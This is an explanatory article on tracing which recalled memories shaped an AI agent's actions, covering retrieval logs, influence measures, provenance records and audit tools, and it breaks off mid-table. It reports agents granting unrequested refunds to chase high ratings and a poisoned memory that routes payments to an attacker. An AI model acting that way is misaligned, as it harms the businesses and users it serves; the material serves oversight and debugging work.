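# Tracing which recalled memories shaped an AI agent's actions

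## How a recalled memory reaches an agent's decision

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions, such as querying a database, sending a message, editing a file or issuing a payment. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, because its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change as the agent works, and each call starts from only the text the surrounding program supplies. To let an agent draw on past work, developers add a memory store, which is a lasting collection of records outside the model, and a search routine that copies a few of those records into the text the model reads before it acts.

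When such an agent does something odd, the cause may be a record from a task weeks ago, the user's wording, the standing instructions, a tool's output, or a habit the model picked up in training. Tracing memories means working out which of the recalled records, if any, changed what the agent did. Developers want to know this so they can correct a bad record, while auditors and customers want to know whether the decision had a decent reason behind it.

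### The agent loop

Call the store $M$. At some point in a task the program forms a query $q$, often just the user's latest message, and a search over $M$ returns the retrieved set $R(M, q)$, usually a handful of records. The program then assembles the context $c$, which is all the text the model will read. From $c$ the model computes probabilities for what could come next, and the program draws an action $a$:

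$$a \sim P(\cdot \mid c), \qquad c = (\text{instructions},\ \text{request},\ \text{steps so far},\ R(M, q))$$

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of agent memory, describes the loop in nearly this form and strictly separates the memory store from what a search returned at a given moment. Because the agent's action is sampled, two runs from an identical context can end in different actions, so a single changed outcome is weak evidence that a memory shaped the action.

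In this set-up, a memory can affect the action only through its text in $c$. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) likewise formally defines memory as acting through the retrieval term, without changing the weights. This makes actions easier to trace, because an experimenter can remove a piece of text from the context and leave everything else unchanged. Some systems do write experience into weights, which is a different and harder problem.

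The search usually ranks records by how close their meaning is to the query. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town of language-model characters, combined closeness with recency and an importance score assigned by a language model. Later systems still borrow from that design, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026). A query can fail to retrieve the record the agent needs. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) gives the example of a user who asks why something crashed. The useful record is a crash log from two sessions ago, which may not resemble the question.

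Memory systems usually add other text to a recalled record before the model reads it. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) prints its full template, which puts a block labelled as past experience between the agent's profile and the current task. The block lists old tasks, each with a short description, a note on whether it succeeded or had issues, and its lessons. It also lists learned procedures, each with a title, a success rate and a strategy. The model reads these labels too, and a high success rate could sway it as much as the strategy listed under it. Because the block is inserted automatically, the agent has no control over what it contains. Other systems give the agent a search tool and let it decide when to look.

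After the agent acts, the program writes something about the task back into the store, and the agent can recall it when making later decisions. Du points out that a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

### Episodes and reflections

Records come in two broad kinds, episodes and reflections. An episode is a record of the observations, actions and result of one past task. Luo and colleagues define the raw version as a time-ordered sequence of observation–action pairs. A reflection is a lesson or summary that the system has drawn from one or more episodes, usually using a language model. Luo and colleagues distinguish between single-task lessons and rules that generalise over many tasks, but both count as reflections here.

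Reflections are shorter than the episodes they summarize and apply more easily to new tasks, but they lose detail. Du imagines a support agent that handles hundreds of returns and distils them into the rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for an express replacement. A sloppier summary of the same cases might be "replacements resolve complaints", which omits both conditions, the damage and the seven-day limit. Luo and colleagues describe a stored reflection as an independent entry that the search can return without the episodes behind it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping links from each abstraction to its supporting episodes.

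### A refund that nobody asked for

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sketches a case that shows the difficulty, told here with a few added details. A customer of an online shop asks about a delayed parcel. The agent can look up shipments and issue refunds, and its context holds records of earlier conversations in which it gave a refund and earned a high score. The agent issues a refund. The customer only wanted to know where the parcel was but is happy to have the money, and the conversation ends with another good rating.

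The fault produces no error message. The refund tool worked, the conversation closed and the customer was happy, but the shop loses money. Qian and colleagues point out that methods that look for the step where a run broke find nothing in such a case. Outcomes are an unreliable guide in more ordinary work too. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) had a language model judge the part that memory played in 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent. The model judged that a memory helped in 383 runs, 89 of which still failed, and did harm in 16, 5 of which still passed.

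Qian and colleagues use the refund case as an illustration and did not test it. The experimental support comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping group. In it, Shao, Ren and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a made-up history of actions and feedback, and placed the history in the context of seven models. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the historically well-rated action against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. With no memory, every model's rate was zero. The cases were designed to elicit this behavior, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often it happens in deployment. The drop to zero shows that the histories mattered, but not which records in them influenced the choice, because the comparison removed all the records at once.

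Shao and colleagues also simulated a service agent for 100 rounds of conversation. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and they identify that incident as the trigger. This is plausible, but it is based on timing alone, which cannot separate the effect of that record from the effect of anything else stored in the same ten rounds.

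### Five claims about one memory

Someone who explains the refund by pointing at an old record could mean any of five things:

1. The record was in the store.
2. The search selected it for this decision.
3. Its text was in the context when the model chose the action.
4. The agent cited it, in its reasoning or in its reply.
5. It made a difference to the action.

A memory system that can recall a fact when asked for it may still fail to supply that fact when it is relevant to another request. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), most of the memory systems tested answered almost perfectly when a user asked directly for a stored fact. But when the fact was relevant to a request that did not mention it, it reached the context in at most 12% of runs. One system could state a user's tree-nut allergy when asked, yet it recommended macarons, which are made with almonds.

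Even a memory the search selects may not reach the model in full. Xu and colleagues record separately what the search returned and what the model received, because a length limit can cut an entry short and some tools return only a preview. If the customer scores had been cut from the old refund records, they could not have prompted the refund, even if they were still in the memory store.

Agents often seem to retrieve a relevant memory without acting on it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on jobs such as refunding an amount that a customer had agreed in an earlier session. In the hardest version, the amount changed and only the latest value counted. The retrieved text contained the correct value in 55 test sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. The automatic check missed some reformatted values, so the true number is probably a little higher.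 The retrieved text often also included outdated values, with nothing to show which value was newest, so the agent may well have followed a different memory in some of the other 25 sessions. Xu and colleagues found the same gap in coding work, where agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant entries unused, depending on the system.

Mishra and Mishra could treat a matching value as a sign that memory had affected the action because agents without memory scored zero on these tasks. In the refund case, however, a model might refund a delayed parcel without any memories because training made it accommodating. Xu and colleagues warn that an action consistent with a recalled record may have been the agent's plan before the record arrived. They look for content specific to the memory or a change of direction right after it is delivered. Even then, they describe their verdicts as observations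 of behaviour and make no claim about what the agent would have done without the memory.

An agent can cite a memory that had no effect on its decision, and it can be influenced by one that its explanation plays down. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) contains examples where the agent recognises the newer of two memories but the outdated one still affects its answer. In another example, about choosing a model to summarise finance reports, the agent concedes that one candidate has better numbers but still recommends the one that a stored preference favours.

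*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* similarly distinguishes preservation, access, utilization and behavioural effect. But it counts only a net improvement at the task as a behavioural effect, while tracing must also cover harmful effects. If the refund records had an effect, they made the agent worse.

### Influence, and the meaning of "without"

The fifth claim needs a definition. Take a memory $m$ in the context $c$ and an action $a$. The influence of $m$ on $a$ is

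$$I(m) = P(a \mid c \text{ with } m) - P(a \mid c \text{ without } m)$$

Suppose the agent issues a refund in 70 of 100 runs with a record in its context and in 10 of 100 without it. The record's influence is the difference between the two rates, 0.6. A negative value means the record made the refund less likely, as a record of a reprimand for over-refunding might. Measuring influence also requires defining what counts as the same action, because "any refund" and "a refund of exactly €40 with this message" will give different numbers.

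The trouble is in the word "without", because a context that lacks $m$ has to contain something. Researchers have made quite different choices:

- Delete the record and leave the rest of the retrieved set alone. The context gets shorter.
- Remove the record from the store and search again. The next-ranked record moves into the free slot, which is called backfill, and it may be another happy refund.
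- Replace the record with a harmless version. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, have a language model strip out the suspect instruction or association and keep the benign facts.
- Compare the record with no history at all. *ConMem* (2026) generates one response from the query alone and another from the query plus a single memory, and counts the memory as neutral if the response does not change.

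In the refund case, the four comparisons test different things. Deletion tests whether the record matters alongside the other recalled records. The second search tests what the live system would do if someone purged the record. Rewriting the record to keep the old conversation but drop the customer's score tests whether the score accounts for the record's influence. The last comparison tests what the record does by itself, and it could show a large effect even when deletion changes nothing. No single comparison is the correct one, so an influence figure is incomplete unless it comes with the alternative used to calculate it.

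### Necessity and sufficiency

The older terms "necessary" and "sufficient", both matters of degree here, help to sort the possible results. Qian and colleagues use them in a method that scores text by its effect on the model's probabilities. They call a sentence necessary if removing it makes the action less likely, and sufficient if the sentence alone gives the action substantial support.

A record is necessary for the refund to the extent that removing it, while keeping the other records, makes refunds less likely. It is sufficient to the extent that refunds remain likely when it is the only memory left. This second test should keep the customer's question and the standing instructions, since how the agent would act without a customer is not of interest. Qian and colleagues' sufficiency test is stricter and keeps only the sentence being tested.

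A recalled record can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. If the context holds three near-identical records of well-rated refunds, any one of them might be enough to lead the agent to a refund, so none is necessary. This is the problem of redundancy, and a test that removes one record at a time will miss the influence of all three. A record can also be necessary without being sufficient. For example, it may lead the agent to a refund only when the context also holds a record saying that refunds under €50 need no approval. Both records are then necessary, but testing each one alone will miss their influence.

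### Repairing a record and defending a decision

A developer who debugs the refund agent wants to know which record to correct, rewrite or quarantine. The content of the records is a poor guide. Pan and colleagues describe an airline-booking agent with five recalled memories, where the one that looks suspicious is a harmless decoy and a routine-looking one supplies an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the second stops the leak of the user's credentials. Still, a developer can reasonably guess, because a wrong guess wastes some time and perhaps loses a useful memory. The developer edits one record at a time, restoring it if the edit fails, until the unwanted refunds stop on a set of test conversations.

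Oversight concerns decisions an agent has already made. A finance manager may want to know why a customer got a refund and whether the agent had a proper basis for it. Showing that a memory influenced the decision does not settle whether the basis was proper. In one run that Qian and colleagues analysed, a fitness-coach agent appropriately recommends gentle exercise because its memory records a knee injury. An explanation of the refund must also persuade someone who may lose by it, so it has to address the other possible causes: the instructions, the customer's wording, the other records and chance. Trying a repair cannot identify the cause, because the refund has already gone out and preventing the next one would not show what caused this one.

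Because an agent's actions vary by chance from run to run, a record can make refunds more common without being the cause of a particular refund. In the earlier example, the agent issued 70 refunds in 100 runs with the record present and 10 in 100 with it absent. At most 10 of the 70 refunds would have happened anyway, so at least 60 of them, or 86%, depended on the record, and a reviewer could report that. If the figures were 70 and 50, the record would still add 20 refunds per 100 conversations, which is enough to make it worth fixing. But the share of refunds that must have depended on the record would be only 20 in 70, or 29%, which is too low to justify telling the finance manager that the record caused a particular refund.

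## What retrieval logs can and cannot show

The natural place to start investigating the unwanted refund is the retrieval log, which records which memories the search selected, when, for which query, and in what form they reached the model. This evidence is easy to collect because the program already has all of it when it assembles the context. A good log shows whether the search selected a particular memory and whether the memory's text reached the model. A log alone can rule out that the memory changed the action, but it cannot confirm that it did.

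### What an entry should hold

A usable log entry lets someone rebuild the text the model read months earlier. Here is a made-up entry for one of the old refund records.

| Field | Refund entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Memory identifier and version | episode 2207, version 3 | Someone may have edited the record since, and a developer needs to know which text to repair |
| Query | "where is my parcel" | Helps explain why this record came up, and whether the search is at fault |
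| Score and rank | 0.83, second of five | Shows how close the record came to missing the cut |
| Text inserted | "Late parcel. Gave full refund. Customer rating 5/5." | The model read this text, which may be shorter than the stored record |
| Position | after the instructions, before the customer's message | The same text may carry a different weight elsewhere in the context |
| Model version | the exact release that responded | Another release would assign different probabilities |
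| Sampling settings | temperature 0.7, seed 41 | They govern how chance enters the choice of action |
| Action | refund of €40 on order 5519 | This is the outcome to explain |

Temperature sets how readily the program picks less likely continuations, and the seed is the starting number for its random draws. Replaying the decision also requires a log of the rest of the context (the instructions, the customer's message, the earlier steps). Logging the scores of the records that just missed selection helps too, because if a developer removed episode 2207 and searched again, one of them would take its place.

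### What tracing standards and tools record

Much tracing software uses shared formats maintained by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each search gets a span, a timed record of one operation. The span must name the kind of operation, but it includes the query and the list of retrieved documents only if a developer turns them on. The list gives at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document, but need not include the document's text or version.

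Under the conventions, tools also should not capture the model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, and recording the arguments of tool calls is optional. With the default settings, the trace of the refund would show that a search ran, a model responded and the agent called the refund tool, but it would contain no memory identifiers, text or refund amount.

Turning on the logging options records most of the missing information. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the available fields, which include the messages in the order the model received them, the temperature, the seed, and the name of the model that responded, which can be more specific than the name the developer requested. The list describes the seed only as making the same result more likely, so recording it does not guarantee an exact repeat.

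The April 2026 version of the conventions listed a retrieval operation but none specific to memory. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that OpenTelemetry moved this part of its work to a separate repository in June and that the new version covers memory operations. In late August, that version was still marked as under development and had no official release, so developers who adopt it now can expect field names to change.

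Latitude is one of the tools built on these formats. Its *Memory tracing* describes a page that shows each store's current contents, every record's history with the differences between versions, and the session behind each change. That would supply the version field in the table above, but the developer has to add a span for every memory operation, and Latitude can display the differences only if content capture is on. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, logs deletions from its agent memory product, as well as the steps that turn recent conversations into lasting records. LangChain's *Agent Memory*, a marketing page, advertises a view of every memory retrieval, storage and context selection. Even if the view is that complete, the developer would still have to work out whether a record in the context had changed the action.

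### Ruling a memory out

Suppose the agent searches the store several times during a task and record $m$ never appears in the results. Compare this run with one that starts from the same store minus $m$. The first search returns the same records in both cases, so the first context $c_1$ is the same text, and the model assigns the same probabilities to every possible action. Whichever action the agent takes, it then forms the same next query, and the second search also returns the same records. The argument repeats until the task ends:

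$$R(M, q_t) = R(M \setminus \{m\}, q_t)\ \text{for every search } t \;\Rightarrow\; c_t = c'_t\ \text{for every } t \;\Rightarrow\; I(m) = 0$$

Here $c'_t$ is the context at step $t$ without $m$ in the store. The conclusion applies to the run that happened. In another run, the agent might by chance make a different query that returns $m$.

*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this inference while training a model to manage a memory store during long conversations. After each turn, the model writes a new entry, merges the new information into an old entry or does nothing, and the system later tests the store with questions. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations that run over many sessions, 74.6% of the entries were never retrieved for any question. The log therefore rules out these entries without extra runs, and Jia and colleagues report that a deletion check confirmed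 this. The share would fall if the benchmark had more questions or the search returned more entries per question, so it can't be used to estimate how much of a shop's memory store goes unread.

The inference holds only if the store can affect the agent solely through reads that the log captures. Jia and colleagues count searches that answer questions, old entries that the managing model sees as candidates for a merge, and entries that the system pulls in by following provenance. A log limited to question-time searches would miss an old refund record that shaped the wording of a newer one during a merge. For the same reason, a log that begins with the disputed conversation cannot rule out influence that passed through something the agent wrote earlier.

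A less obvious requirement is that removing a record the search did not select must leave the selected records unchanged. This holds when each record's score depends only on the record and the query. It can fail for BM25, a common keyword-matching score that gives more weight to words that are rare across the store. Removing one record slightly shifts the other records' scores and can swap two that were nearly tied. The requirement can also fail when a language model picks the best entries from a shortlist, since a rejected entry may have affected how the model ordered the others. Jia and colleagues avoid the shortlist problem by requiring that an entry was never a candidate. For keyword search, a developer can run the search again without the record and compare the results, which needs no call to the model.

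In the refund case, suppose the store holds 4,000 records and the agent made three searches before issuing the refund, each returning five records. If the log is complete and the conditions hold, the reviewer can set aside at least 3,985 records.

### Why a retrieved memory may have done nothing

The remaining 15 records are harder to sort because different contexts can produce the same probabilities, as identical contexts always do. The agent might have refunded the parcel anyway, or another record might have been enough. The retrieval score does not help, because it measures how well a record matches the query, and the search computed it before the model read anything.

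In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) estimate how often retrieved text makes no difference to an answer. They stored the LoCoMo conversations in three forms: raw chunks of three turns, facts extracted by a language model, and one summary per session. They searched each form by similarity of meaning, by keywords (BM25), and by a hybrid method that pools candidates from both and has a language model pick the best five. For each of the nine combinations, GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 questions twice, once with five retrieved entries and once with none. A language model then judged whether each entry was relevant, whether memory had changed the answer, and what had caused any wrong answer.

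| Stored form | Search | Correct | Retrieval failure | Failure to use | Answer unchanged by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | Meaning | 77.9% | 15.8% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| Raw chunks | Keywords | 59.2% | 35.3% | 5.1% | 24.8% |
| Raw chunks | Hybrid | 81.1% | 11.4% | 6.2% | 6.6% |
| Extracted facts | Meaning | 72.2% | 21.2% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Extracted facts | Keywords | 49.4% | 46.3% | 3.9% | 29.2% |
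| Extracted facts | Hybrid | 77.3% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| Summaries | Meaning | 70.1% | 20.4% | 8.1% | 11.4% |
| Summaries | Keywords | 62.7% | 29.8% | 6.4% | 18.1% |
| Summaries | Hybrid | 73.3% | 18.2% | 7.1% | 9.9% |

A retrieval failure means the search did not supply enough information, either because it missed the right entry or because the stored version had lost the detail. A failure to use means at least one relevant entry reached the model and the answer was still wrong. In about 1% of cases, the answer contradicted the retrieved entries.

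Retrieval failures outnumber failures to use what was retrieved in every row. The search method affects accuracy more than the form in which memories are stored. Average accuracy ranges from 57.1% with keyword search to 77.2% with hybrid search, but only from about 66% to about 73% across the three stored forms. Yuan and colleagues report that the stored form changes accuracy by 3 to 8 points for any one search method, but the gap in their own keyword results is 13 points.

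The last column matters most for reading a log. In 6.6% to 29.2% of questions, the model gave the same answer with five memories as with none. A log would list five delivered memories for each of those questions, even though none had a visible effect on the answer. The share is highest where the search was worst, so in many of these cases the model probably had no useful memories to act on. Even in the best configuration, the judge found only 29.4% of the retrieved entries relevant, or about one and a half out of five.

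The comparison is rough. It removes all five memories at once, and it uses only one answer with the memories and one without, so chance could create or hide a difference. The printed prompt without memories also includes an instruction to admit to lacking information if the model cannot answer without the conversation, while the one with memories includes an instruction to try its best regardless. The results come from one model, one benchmark and language-model judges.

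The low rate of failures to use retrieved memories on LoCoMo also seems inconsistent with Mishra and Mishra's tests, where agents often retrieved a correct value but failed to act on it. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. A LoCoMo question asks directly for a stored fact, whereas an agent processing a refund has to notice that the fact applies and choose the newest of several versions. For agents that take actions, the log is likely to be a worse guide to which memories influenced them than the LoCoMo figures suggest.

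### Gaps, changed stores and private text

An investigator can rule out a memory only if the log has no gaps, and gaps are hard to see. If the log shows no search before the refund, either no search ran or the program failed to record one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this ambiguity for whole phases of an agent's run. It suggests explicit markers at the start and end of each phase but describes the problem as open. The equivalent for a memory store would be to log every search, including those that return nothing.

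When a log holds the query but not the results, running the search again can't reliably recover them, because the store has since changed. In the refund case, the program has since written a record of the disputed refund, including its good rating, and that record may well match the query better than anything the original search found. The investigator would then see the refund listed among its own causes. Some systems also replace an old fact when a newer one supersedes it, and the text behind the decision is then gone.

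Jia and colleagues keep every old version of an entry and rule out deletion, partly because deletion would let the managing model destroy evidence. An investigator can then reconstruct the memory store as it was at the time of the refund. The investigator also needs the same version of the search software, because a newer model for comparing meanings would rank the same records differently.

Logging the inserted text means nobody has to reconstruct it later, but it can put private data in the log. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to user data as reasons to leave content out by default. A refund record may include a customer's name, address and complaint, and a copy can remain in the log after the customer has the original deleted from the store. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the content in separate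 storage, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace. A program can also log a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. An auditor can use the hash to check that a surviving copy matches the inserted text, but not to recover a deleted copy.

A log must keep the full text of the records if someone will use it to replay the agent's decision. If the log is only for ruling out memories that could not have influenced the decision, the identifiers of every candidate record are enough, so a shop can avoid keeping a second copy of a customer's complaint.

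### Auditability and record-keeping

Nian and colleagues argue that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable. By accountable they mean that an auditor can determine whether the system followed policy and who or what was responsible for a violation. An auditable system produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. They set five conditions:

- The log preserves each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it.
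- It covers the whole run, including retries and approvals.
- It holds the information needed to check the policy.
- It links the action to a chain of responsible components.
- Nobody can alter it unnoticed.

According to a proposition in the paper, if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant steps recorded, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it holds. Suppose the shop forbids the agent to use one customer's records when serving another. Nobody could tell from a log of a million retrievals, each with its query, score and text, whether the agent broke that rule unless the log also showed whose record each one was. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts: comply, violate and undecidable.

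Developers seem to neglect Nian and colleagues' condition on tampering the most. They can meet it, in increasing order of strength, with a log that only permits additions, entries chained together by hashes, or digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed would expose tampering. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found few reports of such protection in the 71 works they surveyed for *From Agent Traces to Trust*. Nian and colleagues' evidence suggests that speed is a weak reason to omit it, since checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

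An agent could meet all five conditions and still leave the finance manager's question unanswered. A machine can check the policies in this framework, such as whether an approval came before a payment. But a rule against giving refunds merely because earlier refunds earned high ratings concerns the reason for the action, which no field in the log records. The chain of responsibility, from user to agent to tool, identifies components but doesn't test whether a recalled record affected the action. Retrieval logs mainly cover what happened in a run, which Wang and colleagues distinguish from what influenced the outcome and what evidence supports it. They note that a false memory can cause an action but provide no supporting evidence.

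European law requires less detail than Nian and colleagues ask for. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and support monitoring of the system in use. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk group, and the article does not mention recalled memories for any system. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record, among other things, the database searched and the input that led to a match.

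## Tracing a memory back to its sources

Suppose the retrieval log for the disputed refund includes this reflection: "Refund late parcels at once. Customers rate this highly." A developer won't find that sentence in the old conversations, because a language model composed it after reading several episodes. To trace the lesson to those episodes, the developer needs a provenance record. The program has to write that record when it creates the memory, because the memory's wording alone rarely identifies its sources.

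### What a provenance record keeps

Here is a made-up history for the reflection. In March, the program gave a summarising model episodes 2207 and 2215. In both, the carrier had lost the parcel, and the agent refunded the customer, who rated the conversation 5/5. The model wrote version 1: "If the carrier has lost a parcel, refund at once. Customers rate this highly." In April, the program merged version 1 with episode 2391, in which a parcel was only a few days late, and the merged version left out the condition that the parcel be lost.

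Links to the three episodes would let the developer check the lesson against what happened and see that two of the refunds were for lost parcels. To show when the condition disappeared, the record must also keep version 1 and the operation that produced each version, with its time and prompt. Without them, the developer may correct the sentence but leave in place a merging prompt that will cause errors in the next one. The record should also say who wrote the text, because a manager's typed instruction deserves more trust than a model's generalisation from three cases. And it should give the period in which the memory applies, since the shop may change its refund policy.

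PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, supplies common names for the parts of such a history. W3C's *PROV-DM*, the data model at its core, has entities (things such as a record or a text), activities (processes that create, use or change entities) and agents, which bear responsibility for them. A PROV agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the summarising model counts as one. In these terms, the history of the reflection is a small graph:

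| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, version 1 | wasGeneratedBy | Summarising run, 3 March |
| Summarising run | used | Episodes 2207 and 2215 |
| Summarising run | wasAssociatedWith | The summarising model (exact release) |
| Reflection, version 1 | wasDerivedFrom | Episodes 2207 and 2215 |
| Reflection, version 2 | wasGeneratedBy | Merging run, 20 April |
| Merging run | used | Reflection, version 1, and episode 2391 |
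| Reflection, version 2 | wasRevisionOf | Reflection, version 1 |
| Reflection, version 1 | wasInvalidatedBy | Merging run, 20 April |

The links point from result to source, so the developer starts at version 2 and follows them back. Comparing the merging run's inputs with its output shows where the condition went missing.

The rows for "used" links are easy to fill in because the program knows what it put in the prompt and can log each link as it runs. But if the March prompt had contained ten episodes, the log would show ten inputs, and someone would have to judge which of them the lesson came from. The program could ask the summarising model to name its sources, but Wang and colleagues rate such self-reports as the weakest origin a link can have. Listing all ten is safer. The list will include episodes that contributed nothing, but an investigator can use it to rule out any episode that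 was in neither the prompt nor the texts behind it.

PROV also lacks some relations that agent memory needs, so Wang and colleagues added ones for one text supporting or contradicting another. They also redefined invalidation. In PROV it ends an entity's existence, but a memory store may keep a record that nobody should rely on any longer.

### Links that survive merging and updates

Zep (2026), a company that sells memory software, describes the design of its own deployed product. In its example, an agent retrieves the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy," which the software synthesised from a hospital record, a laboratory report and something the patient typed into a chat. A doctor would give those sources different weight, but the sentence reads the same whichever it came from.

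Zep argues that storing a source's identifier next to each fact works when software copies a value from one place to another, but not when a language model extracts the facts. Several sources can contribute to one fact, the program may merge two entries for the same person, and new information can supersede a fact after the program has stored the identifier.

Zep therefore keeps every raw source word for word and lists the sources of each derived fact. (It calls any raw source an episode, including a document chunk or a data record, which is broader than the word's use here.) If the software merges "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person, the merged entry keeps the sources of both. When a later source repeats or contradicts a fact, the software adds that source to the fact's list. It marks a contradicted fact as no longer valid but doesn't delete it, and it stores when the fact was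 true separately from when the system recorded it. The number of linked sources therefore doesn't measure support for a fact, because one of them may be the source that contradicted it.

Developers can also tag sources, as verified for example, and filter derived facts by their sources' tags. How many sources must be verified depends on whether it is worse to use a false fact or to miss a true one. In Zep's view, an unverified report of an allergy should still block a prescription, but an agent should treat consent to a procedure as given only if every source is verified. The shop could tag episodes in which a manager approved the refund and let the agent recall only reflections whose sources all carry that tag. This would keep version 2 out of the context if no manager had approved the refund in episode 2391.

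The links also matter when someone deletes a source, because a fact is removed only if no remaining source supports it. Zep acknowledges that its software does not rewrite summaries that draw on both the deleted source and others, so those summaries can still contain some of the deleted content.

This is a vendor's account. It reports no test of how often the links are correct, and it does not explain how the software decides which of several sources in one prompt contributed to a fact.

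### Genuine sources and outdated memories

A memory may no longer hold even if it is correctly linked to its source. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three relations. Provenance links a statement to its source, invalidation links it to any later event that stops it from applying, and support links it to the point in the current task for which it can serve as evidence. In the paper's example, a hotel confirmation can still be traced to a genuine source after the hotel has cancelled the booking.

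The refund reflection can pass the first check, since three customers did give 5/5, and still fail the other two. If the shop decided in May to offer vouchers for late parcels, the reflection no longer applies, even though the episodes haven't changed. The ratings are evidence that refunds please customers, but they don't establish that this customer was due one. The source may also be wrong, since a customer could have lied about a missing parcel. Xiong and colleagues note that checking a link does not prove the source statement true.

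None of the three relations settles whether the agent would have issued the refund without the reflection.

Invalidation is hard to record because the event that makes a memory obsolete may not mention that memory. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a train recommendation that becomes useless when the travellers change their destination. Their system, TRACE, is for agents that rejoin a team after its plans have changed. It first applies any recorded replacement or cancellation. A language model then suggests which later events might undermine each old memory, and a second check examines each pair of memory and event against the original observations.

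The results suggest that recorded links handle the easy cases. On Memora, a benchmark in which new information explicitly replaces old, TRACE brought no consistent gain over simpler methods. On the part of the STALE benchmark where the conflict is only implied, TRACE scored 52.3% overall with a Qwen model, while the best of five simpler methods scored 30.0%. The full system rejected outdated information only about half the time (50.5%), and that rate fell to 19.5% when Xiong and colleagues switched off the search for implied conflicts. In a smaller test, a rival method that updates the stored state as new events arrive scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9%, but it used about four times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

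### Finding the operation at fault

A developer with a full provenance graph can look for the step that spoiled a memory, as with the April merge, but in a real system the graph is too large to read through. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search the graph, starting from a question that the system answered wrongly.

The method first adds tracing statements to the memory system's source code. Whenever the system stores, updates, searches or answers, these statements record the operation and its inputs and outputs. The records form a graph of operations (such as a model call or a search) and variables (such as a message, a stored memory or a prompt), which correspond roughly to PROV's activities and entities. An operation that rewrites a memory in place creates a new version of the variable, so the graph keeps the old text. The graphs average about 2,260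 nodes and 3,610 edges. They contain only what the developers chose to record, so a missing tracing statement can hide a fault.

The search looks for what Deng and colleagues call the earliest decisive faulty operation. An operation $o$ is a candidate if it meets three conditions:

- it is faulty;
- every operation upstream of it worked correctly;
- replacing its output with the correct one would lead to a right answer, on the assumption that every operation downstream then works perfectly.

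If $D$ is the set of candidates and $t_o$ the time at which an operation ran, the target is the earliest of them:

$$o^* = \arg\min_{o \in D} t_o$$

In the refund case, the summarising run in March was correct, but the merge in April wrongly dropped the condition about lost parcels. The merge is the earliest decisive fault, because if the condition were restored and the agent followed the reflection properly, it would tell the customer where the parcel is.

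In the real shop, the agent might have issued the refund even with a correct reflection, because the context also held episode 2207 and its high rating. The merge would still count as decisive, because the definition assumes that nothing else goes wrong in later steps. Calling the merge decisive is therefore a claim about an ideal system, and a weaker one than claiming that the faulty reflection influenced this refund. Deng and colleagues use the ideal run only to define the target and never carry it out. Repairing an early memory could mean replaying hundreds of later interactions, and a later step might still fail. The definition also covers only single faults. Failures that need two independent repairs require a set of operations, which Deng and colleagues define but leave to future work.

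The search starts from the original messages. The program joins the question to the correct answer and searches for the combined text by both keyword and meaning. The eight best-matching messages and the question form a list of variables to explore. The model takes the earliest variable on the list, inspects every operation that involves it and judges whether each one worked. If an operation worked, the model adds its relevant outputs to the list. The search stops when the model finds the fault or after 200 rounds.

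A variant called MemTrace-OBS drops the links between variables. It turns the operations into a chronological text log and gives the model a tool to search it.

### How well the search works

To test both versions, Deng and colleagues ran four memory systems on questions from LoCoMo and two other conversation benchmarks. One system keeps the conversation in the context, up to a length limit, and another stores it in chunks. The other two are Mem0, which extracts facts and can later update or delete them, and EverMemOS, which has a more elaborate search. The runs produced 1,514 failures. Annotators reviewed randomly selected failures until they had 40 genuine faults from each system, 160 in all.

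Three annotators labelled each case and decided by majority vote, or by discussion if there was no majority. Before discussion, pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of cases. All three were on the author team, and their labelling tool automatically suggested a fault, which may have swayed them. In selecting the 160 cases, they also excluded 67 in which the benchmark's question or answer was defective and 3 in which the automatic judge had wrongly marked an answer as incorrect. About 30% of the apparent failures they reviewed were therefore not the memory system's fault, which is a reason to check that an error is real before tracing it.

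With GPT-5.4 doing the search, the results were as follows. The baseline gives the model the log in one piece.

| Method | Found the faulty operation | Named the right type of error | Tokens per case |
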